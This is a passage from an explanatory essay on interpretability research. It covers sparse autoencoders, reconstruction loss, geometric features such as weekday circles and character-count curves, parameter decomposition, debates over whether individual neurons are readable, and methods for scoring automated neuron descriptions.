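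Their unstable latents also mattered less. They were active about 0.18% of the time, against 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of spelling. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for their rarity, still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Individual unstable latents didn't recur, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. The SAEs had apparently divided that subspace along different axes, much as the rotated code did with colour and shape. This is a decent partial defence of SAEs, but someone who wants to rely on a single latent should first check that it survives retraining, which few people can afford to do for a large model.

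A different problem is that the features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues describe an earlier case in which one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Such a split may only add detail, but the larger SAEs they tested also captured information that smaller ones had missed. When they moved latents from the larger SAEs into the smaller ones, many improved the reconstruction.

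Larger dictionaries also merge features that smaller ones keep separate. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one may use nine, one for each combination, such as blue squares. Merging lowers the sparsity penalty. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions and both have strength 1, the penalty is 2 with two separate latents and √2, or about 1.41, with a single latent along their sum. A separate latent for blue would give a researcher a prediction for a blue hexagon, but the nine merged latents do not.

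Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that no single dictionary size is correct, and advise trying several and choosing the one that suits the task.

The training data also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite a study in which SAEs agreed better across random seeds when they were trained on text generated by the model itself than on outside text. More worryingly, they cite Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on untrained transformers with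 random weights still produced latents with plausible automatic descriptions.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers can replace a model's original activation with an SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, proposed expressing this loss in performance as the amount of training compute that would produce an equally bad model. By this measure, the best result he knew of came from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which described an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. With the reconstruction inserted at one layer, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about 10% of its compute. Bushnaq guessed that the figure for most SAEs was between 1% and 10%.

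Many papers instead report "loss recovered", which compares the model's loss when using the SAE with its loss when the layer is wiped out. In an example from a reply to Bushnaq, the original model has a loss of 2, the SAE raises it to 3, and wiping out the layer raises it to 13. The SAE has then recovered 10 of the 11 points, or 91%, even though the rise from 2 to 3 may undo most of the model's training.

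Defenders of SAEs accept the measurement but dispute how much it matters. One reply is that an SAE can be useful despite a large loss of effective compute, and that researchers should judge it by what it helps them do. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also treats reconstruction as only a means of getting the latents. Still, a prediction based on the latents accounts for only the part of the activation that they capture.

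### Results on practical tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs are useful for probing. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and trained some probes on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B and others on up to 128 SAE latents. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. They did this both with and without SAE probes among the candidates.

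With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes gave no average gain on scarce or imbalanced data either, although they should have helped there because a short list of meaningful latents offers fewer ways to overfit. On eight sets of shifted inputs, SAE probes often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression. In one of these tests, the researchers trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then changed the language. The follow-up post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that better reconstruction may be a poor predictor of better performance on tasks like these.

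In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a practical task, detecting users who ask a chatbot for something harmful. They trained probes on prompts with some kinds of jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) and tested them on other datasets and other jailbreaks. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect on these unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

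The SAEs had learned from ordinary text, so the team trained them further on chat conversations, which closed about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the reconstructions than on the original activations, so the reconstructions had evidently lost some of the relevant information. The team gave SAE research a lower priority but still found SAEs useful for exploration, because they had quickly exposed formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, that would have let a probe separate harmful from harmless prompts by their formatting rather than their harmfulness.

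Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might fail this test. He argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and they may not, however good the concepts are. A commenter in the same thread added that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the one people used to label the prompts. In that case, an SAE that had correctly found the model's concept would look worse than a linear probe, which can fit the human labels directly. The commenter suggested predicting what the model will do instead, such as whether it will refuse.

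That seems to measure the right thing, since an explanation of a network ought to predict its behaviour. But the objection doesn't help anyone who needs a detector for harmful requests today, and it doesn't account for the information lost in the reconstructions. Marks himself thinks of SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering, only loosely connected to the model's mechanisms. On that view, SAEs are a good source of hypotheses that each need testing.

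### Days of the week on a circle

Some variables fit badly on a line. If Monday to Sunday lie in order along one direction, Sunday is as far from Monday as possible, although it comes just before. A circle solves this by placing day *d* at

(cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7)).

Neither coordinate is enough by itself. With Monday at *d* = 0, the first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday.

Engels and colleagues found such circles by grouping SAE latents that point in similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructs. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. By this definition, latitude and longitude might count as two separate features, but the two coordinates of the circle don't, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

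They then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got only 8, although it has the circle too, so once again finding a structure didn't show that the model could use it. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the output towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation did.

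This shows that the models get the day from the circle, but not how they do the addition. Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, rather than rotating around the circle by, for example, two-sevenths of a turn to add two days.

Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's point slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", shifted it by a similar amount. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.

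Moving Wednesday's point on the circle halfway towards Thursday changed the hour the model predicted in a sentence like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" by less than 0.02 hours. If the circle represented time of day, the move should have made the predicted hour later. Moving the point the same distance along a direction outside the circle's plane, which the researchers had derived from early and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

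The arcs between days didn't represent doubt about the day either. When a prompt was evenly divided between two days, most activations stayed in line with one of them and moved 21–27% closer to the centre. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They also found that small changes near a day have little effect on later layers, while changes between days have a large effect. They caution that nobody yet knows how reliably this pattern identifies the states a model uses. Weekdays are also discrete, so a continuous variable such as colour might behave differently.

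### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a variable in Claude 3.5 Haiku that has many more values. When text has a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where each line will break, although it receives only tokens, not the layout. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring the line to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

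When Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of the variation took six dimensions. A linear probe could still read the count from an early layer with an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so an accurate linear probe doesn't show that the model keeps the count along a single direction. The researchers explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each of the 150 counts its own dimension would be wasteful, and a straight line would leave neighbouring counts hard to distinguish. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps them further apart.

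A crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, split this curve into ten latents. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so two latents were active together at most character counts, and their relative strengths gave the position between them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this tiling. Someone who examined only one of these latents would describe it as "around 45 characters into the line", which is accurate but doesn't show that the latent is part of a counter. In the other arrangement they describe, a small group of latents spans the whole space in which the curve lies.

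Two interventions supported the curve as the better unit to explain. Deleting the subspace that contains the curve hurt the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it wasn't. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the researchers changed only the subspace's six dimensions.

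The geometry also makes the next steps easier to follow. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width when the limit is near. The model then places the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a weighted sum can separate the words that fit from those that don't. The researchers used this account to predict that certain character sequences would disrupt the count, and confirmed that they did.

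Describing the same process with separate latents requires many more pieces and connections, which Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. Avoiding it took them a lot of time, and they had to know already that the variable was a character count. If nobody knows how to parametrise a concept, researchers may have only the separate latents to work with.

### Decomposing the weights instead

Bushnaq has a more basic objection to dictionaries of activations. A model might represent 1,000 animals as points in a space of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Circuits that look up facts about elephants would read the elephant direction, and circuits that handle allergies would read the furriness direction. A dictionary can't give both kinds of direction their true strengths, because the animals alone already add up to the whole activation and so do the attributes, so including both would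 count everything twice. A dictionary of only animals would give the allergy circuit a thousand small connections, and a dictionary of only attributes would give the elephant circuit fifty.

A critic replied that the attributes are the real units and an elephant is just a bundle of them. Bushnaq answered that some bundles have their own circuits, which would be hard to recognise by looking only at attributes. If he is right, it makes sense to find the circuits first and then see which directions they read.

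Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a first version, which needed too much compute for large networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the compute needed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) then applied a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a small but complete language model.

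VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, plus a remainder that training keeps small:

**W** = **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + … + remainder.

Each piece, or subcomponent, outputs **u**, scaled by how much of the direction **v** its input contains. If the input contains none of **v**, removing the subcomponent has no effect. A second network learns to estimate how important each subcomponent is for every token, from 0 to 1. Training rewards this network for marking as few subcomponents as possible as important, and also rewards subcomponents that are rarely needed.

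VPD's main safeguard is to check these estimates by scaling the supposedly unimportant subcomponents down by different amounts and requiring the network's output to stay nearly the same. Removing them all together would be too easy a test, because two large subcomponents could cancel each other exactly, so that deleting both would change nothing while deleting only one would change the output greatly. VPD therefore tries random combinations and also searches for the combinations that change the output most.

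This requirement also discourages the splitting that affects SAEs. If VPD replaced one real mechanism with many narrow copies and marked only one as important for each input, the others would switch back on during the test and distort the result. *Attribution based parameter decomposition* similarly argues that the pieces in the first version can't multiply freely, because they have to add up to the original weights. Braun and colleagues checked this by running VPD with half, twice and four times the usual number of available subcomponents. The number it used stayed about the same, whereas the activation-based methods they compared used more as their dictionaries grew.

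Their model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. One subcomponent in an attention layer responded to "and", "or", "but" and "&". Most of the subcomponents that determine where attention goes had weights in every head, which suggests that a single head may be the wrong unit for explaining attention. The researchers also used what they had learned to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emoticons.

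The decomposition is far from exact, as the same conversion into training compute shows:

| Subcomponents in use (without the remainder) | Loss on new text | Training compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones scaled down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Braun and colleagues compare the last two rows with the 10% for GPT-4, and note in VPD's favour that it replaced weights throughout the model, while the SAE replaced one layer. I wouldn't read much into this comparison because the two models differ so much in size. The results of a determined search for damaging combinations of subcomponents are more informative. After 20 steps of searching, the output differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, and after 160 steps by 25,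 so some subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant still matter in some combinations. Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every such attack, but they don't regard this one as robust.

SAEs and VPD both learn their units in a second round of training, which involves its own choices. Neurons are already part of the network, so they don't need this training. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE latents do.

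## Whether single neurons can be read directly

Researchers first tried to read deep networks through individual neurons, but by 2023 much of the field had moved on to learned dictionaries. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons because they misread the evidence, some of which he had helped produce. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools.

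### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known example of a neuron that is hard to read directly is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* uses it to illustrate a neuron that several separate features can activate strongly. If nothing connects cats with cars, knowing that the neuron responds to cats doesn't help predict what else it responds to.

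In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit that seemed to explain such mixtures. A neuron for cars appeared to pass its signal to a group of unrelated neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network stored the car signal in a combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover it. *Zoom In*, which they published with colleagues in 2020, used this circuit to introduce the idea of superposition.

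Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) scored the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most lenient measure.

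### The argument that the examples were misread

Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Unlike "cats and cars", this description predicts that other V-shaped objects will activate the neuron and that a car seen from an angle that hides the V won't.

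He objects to the dog circuit as an example of superposition because he finds no later neuron that reads the combination. If the network had stored the car among the dog neurons, some later part of the network would have to recover it. He calls the circuit ordinary generalisation and composition, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for superposition.

InceptionV1's last layer had been another reason for pessimism, because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames design problems that overloaded the later layers, and says weak tools made the problem worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. He now counts 99–100% of the last layer's neurons as easily interpretable.

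Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had several for specific cars. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the strangest mixtures. This result is probably the best evidence in the essay, since the two accounts predict different results, although it relies on his own judgement of which neurons make sense.

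Some networks are less readable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, another early image network, with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The neurons gave explanations that were less complete and harder to understand. Cammarata could reply that old designs are messy, as he has said of InceptionV1. If so, readability depends on the architecture, and researchers have to check it again for each new one.

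### How neurons grow

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron adds meanings during training that are related to those it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two apparently unrelated triggers.

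He first described the pattern in a 2021 paper on image models. He has since watched neurons develop over training, and reports that the pattern holds wherever he has looked. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find, they too were starting to respond to neighbouring features.

With hindsight, a chain of associations can connect almost any two things. Observing the steps in order during training is a decent safeguard against this. A stricter test would be to show people a neuron halfway through training and see whether they can predict better than chance what else it will come to respond to. Even when the history makes sense, a description of the finished neuron has to include these later responses. Someone told only that the neuron detects the letters *iy* would wrongly expect it not to respond to "do it yourself".

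### What "90 percent of poles" means

Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, counts "poles", because neurons in many recent models can have strong activations of either sign. Such a neuron takes two weighted sums of its input **x**, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a function called SiLU:

*a* = SiLU(**g** · **x**) × (**u** · **x**), where SiLU(*z*) = *z* σ(*z*).

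SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the gate determines whether the neuron can respond strongly. With a gate of 3, the activation is about 5.7 if the up value is 2 and about −5.7 if it is −2. The activation scales a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, so the two signs, called poles, change the stream in opposite directions.

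In preliminary audits, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

The figure would be lower if it counted whole neurons instead of poles. A neuron that responded to chess when its activation was positive and to tax law when it was negative would count as two poles with one job each, although the whole neuron would have two jobs. If 90% of poles qualified and the two poles of a neuron were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

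The estimate also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the rater ignores it. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations include stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. A rater who looks only at the strongest activations would see one subject instead of several related ones. Raters also have to decide whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of strong activations aren't arbitrary mixtures.

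The models, the tools and the criterion all changed between the two results, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a measured improvement. Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the number, and says he kept it because early readers wanted a rough figure.

He also describes an error in the other direction. The tool used to judge the *Titanic* neuron had listed some of the neuron's activations as unrelated, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

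### Whether the weak activations matter

If a network hardly uses its weak activations, it's reasonable to ignore them when describing a neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, many of the MLP blocks are split into smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

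For each token, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

Tigges and colleagues call the effect on the model modest, but a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. By the conversion Braun and colleagues used for their small model, a 2.9% rise in loss would make that model equivalent to one trained with 27% to 82% of the compute. The numbers for Qwen would differ, but the example is a reason not to treat the deleted activations as noise.

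The second part of the study examines what neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones used it, then grouping the resulting small circuits into "modes". The researchers did this rather than rely on comparing passages, because two passages can look unrelated and still activate a neuron for the same purpose. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all the causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

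Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They report that the strongest activations are the easiest to describe, and that descriptions written by AI agents can predict when a neuron will fire.

All of this depends on which texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents produced the results, and whether the same neurons would be as easy to explain on gibberish, jailbreaks, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that shows one behaviour on ordinary web pages could have another that those pages never trigger. A useful minimum standard, suggested in the post, is that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would.

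### The count across 23 models

The sparsity result also came from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Besides the experts that the router chooses, this model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues deleted nothing from it. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the shared expert is counted. Ranking all active neurons together was more efficient, and keeping 12% of them limited the rise in loss to 2.9%.

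The study held the limit at 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no router and use every neuron on every token, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

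| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Part of the rise may come from setting the limit at 2.9% of each model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so their absolute allowance is smaller. Still, 286,000 active neurons are far too many for anyone to read. If Cammarata's 2–4% of unexplained poles applied to the largest Gemma, about 5,700 to 11,400 of those neurons would have no explanation on any one token. The true number might be lower, since strong activations seem easier to describe.

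The study also examined why neurons in mixture-of-experts models look so selective. In two such models, the neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of with the router. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from sorting the inputs beforehand. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

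The title "LLMs are not already clean" is a stronger claim than these measurements support. They show how many neurons a model needs, but a model could need 286,000 neurons and each could still have one clear function. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

### What a neuron writes

The *Titanic* neuron's link to "boat" is easier to see from its output than from the text that activates it. Whatever its input, a neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector **w** to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore try to translate that vector into words.

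The logit lens is a simple way to do this. As Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, the lens takes a vector from the middle of the model and applies the model's final step, which turns a vector into a score for every token. This amounts to assuming that the later layers contribute nothing.

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which takes the later layers into account. The method comes from work at Anthropic by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who used it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement: nudge the residual stream at one layer, record how the final layer moves, and average the response over many positions and prompts. The average is a matrix **J**, and multiplying by the matrix **U** that produces the token scores gives the typical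 effect of a neuron with activation *a*:

change in token scores ≈ *a* **U** **J** **w**.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so it adds a negative multiple of **w**. If the lens gave **w** a score of −2 for "John", an activation of −3 would raise the score for "John" by 6.

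One of the three objections to neurons that the study addresses is that they mix unrelated things. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This doesn't contradict the older evidence, which mostly concerned what makes neurons fire. For example, the John neuron fires in two unrelated contexts but contributes the same thing in both. Whether "John" is a single concept is debatable, since the two Johns share only a name.

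Another objection was that layers represent the same concept differently, so nobody could compare neurons across layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Researchers can therefore describe neurons throughout the model with much the same vocabulary.

The last objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Llama's facts are distributed, like the words in Hinton and colleagues' spelling network, but the pieces are easier to recognise.

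The J-lens averages over many contexts, so it can miss what a neuron's output does in an unusual one. It also describes everything in terms of tokens, which works better for "John" than for a quantity such as the position along a line of text, which Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks to place line breaks.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they output, without using labelled training examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

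### Where superposition may remain

Even if neurons mostly have one function each, their outputs must fit into a much smaller space. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, all writing to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, therefore expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She limits the claim to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

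Besides pointing to the greater need for compression in the residual stream, she argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. In the earlier example with three topics in a plane, a ReLU removed the interference only when a single topic was present. A network that computed with such codes at every layer would have to keep the errors from building up.

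Linsefors's remaining reason is that VPD, the weight decomposition described earlier, found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP blocks than there were neurons. This is weaker evidence, because VPD is trained to use few subcomponents and the model was small. Her position is compatible with *Toy Models of Superposition*, whose basic networks compressed features into a layer without a nonlinear function. In that respect the layer is more like a residual stream than a set of neurons.

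Crowding in the residual stream makes the connections between neurons hard to read, even when the neurons themselves are clear. The direct connection from one neuron to a later one is the dot product of the vector the first writes and the vector the second reads. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a dot product of about 1/64 in magnitude, so almost every pair of neurons has some connection, whether or not it serves a function in the model.

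Turner, Wu and Batson (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026) call useless or harmful connections interference weights. Some are large enough to look like part of a mechanism, although the two components they connect are never active together. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found that many connections between learned features went unused across millions of tokens. A circuit drawn from the weights alone would include connections like these.

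### From neurons to a whole computation

Tracing a particular answer instead of reading all the weights is one way to avoid unused connections. Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce did this in November 2025, almost a year before Cammarata's essay, using gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to an output. In the simplest form, the estimate is the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with the activation. A neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 gets a contribution of 2, which is roughly how far the output would fall if the activation were zero.

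One backward pass gives these estimates for all the neurons at once, and the researcher keeps the neurons with the largest contributions. The resulting circuits can be small and still faithful to the model. This partly answers the worry about 286,000 neurons, because that count covers all the neurons the model needs to keep its overall loss down, and explaining a single answer may require far fewer. The estimates are only approximate for large changes, so researchers still have to check them by intervening.

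The critics MIT Technology Review consulted doubted that Cammarata's essay had changed much. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals are understood, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

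These comments came before Goodfire's technical paper, and given that paper, "hunch" is too harsh a word for the sparsity results. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because labelling each part correctly falls far short of explaining how the parts produce an answer.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. In *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, Goodfire researcher Bissell (2025) presented the company's product Ember as part of a case for intervening directly on models' internal features. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest makes studies by outsiders such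 as inneratom-ai and Shone and Dunlap more valuable, whatever they find.

Even Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, doesn't expect neurons to be enough. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLP blocks as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need parameter decomposition for attention and another method for the residual stream.

A researcher can predict that switching off the John neuron will lower the score for "John" after prompts about the fourth Gospel and about password cracking. The model may still answer "John", because other neurons contribute to the same fact. To predict the model's answer to a new question about the Gospels, the researcher must also know whether the neuron will activate, which depends on the outputs of earlier neurons and the information attention heads have copied from other words.

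## Writing descriptions in words and scoring them

A description of the John neuron in words is useful if someone can use it to predict whether the neuron will activate on a new passage without running the model. To score the description, researchers can have a judge predict the activations from it without seeing them, then compare the predictions with the actual activations.

Suppose a neuron activates on the word "stop" only where it means a bus stop. A researcher runs the model on a large collection of text and picks out the passages that activate the neuron most. An explainer, either a person or a language model, reads some of these passages with the activations marked and drafts a description, perhaps "the word 'stop'". A judge, usually another language model, then uses the description to predict where the neuron will activate in new passages, without seeing the activations. The researcher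 compares these predictions with the real values.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this procedure in a project Cammarata had started, using GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that larger explainers wrote slightly better descriptions and larger judges made better predictions, though people's predictions were still better. It also reports that scores fell steeply as the model being explained got larger.

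### Simulation, detection and generation

OpenAI's judge simulated the neuron by predicting its activation on every token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose "stop" appears ten times in 1,000 tokens of test text, and the neuron is equally active on six of those ten and inactive everywhere else. A judge that relies on the description "the word 'stop'" predicts the same activation on all ten and none elsewhere. Four of those ten predictions are wrong, yet the correlation is 0.77.

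EleutherAI, a research group, objects that simulation favours broad descriptions, because the judge can predict that the neuron activates on a word in every context and still get a high correlation, even if the neuron responds to that word only in some contexts. This bias can be worse when most of the test passages activate the neuron, because the judge will then rarely see the word in a context where the neuron is inactive.

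EleutherAI also tried detection, in which the judge only has to classify whether a whole passage activates the unit. This is easier, so smaller and cheaper models can do it reliably, and researchers can test more passages from more varied sources. However, a judge can classify a passage correctly while misidentifying the word that activates the unit.

A third method generates new inputs from the description and checks whether they activate the unit. *COSY* (2024) does this for image networks, using a text-to-image model. Generation can expose a description that is too broad, since sentences about stopping a car would not activate the bus-stop neuron. It is much worse at exposing one that is too narrow. The neuron that detects both the letters "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself" could pass with the description "the letters *iy*", because inputs generated from that description would be unlikely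 to include the phrase.

Huang and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions as strict claims. As a claim about inputs, "the word 'stop'" means that the neuron activates on every "stop" and on nothing else. As a claim about causes, it means that the model relies on this neuron to represent the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates as claims about inputs, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. As the bus-stop example shows, a description can have a high error rate and still score a high correlation. The lack of causal effect is less surprising, because the explainer had seen only what activates each neuron, not how the neuron affects the output.

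### What 95% accuracy means for a rare event

Tigges and colleagues used all three methods on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with descriptions AI agents wrote after running experiments. In the detection test, the judge distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In the generation test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token corpus.

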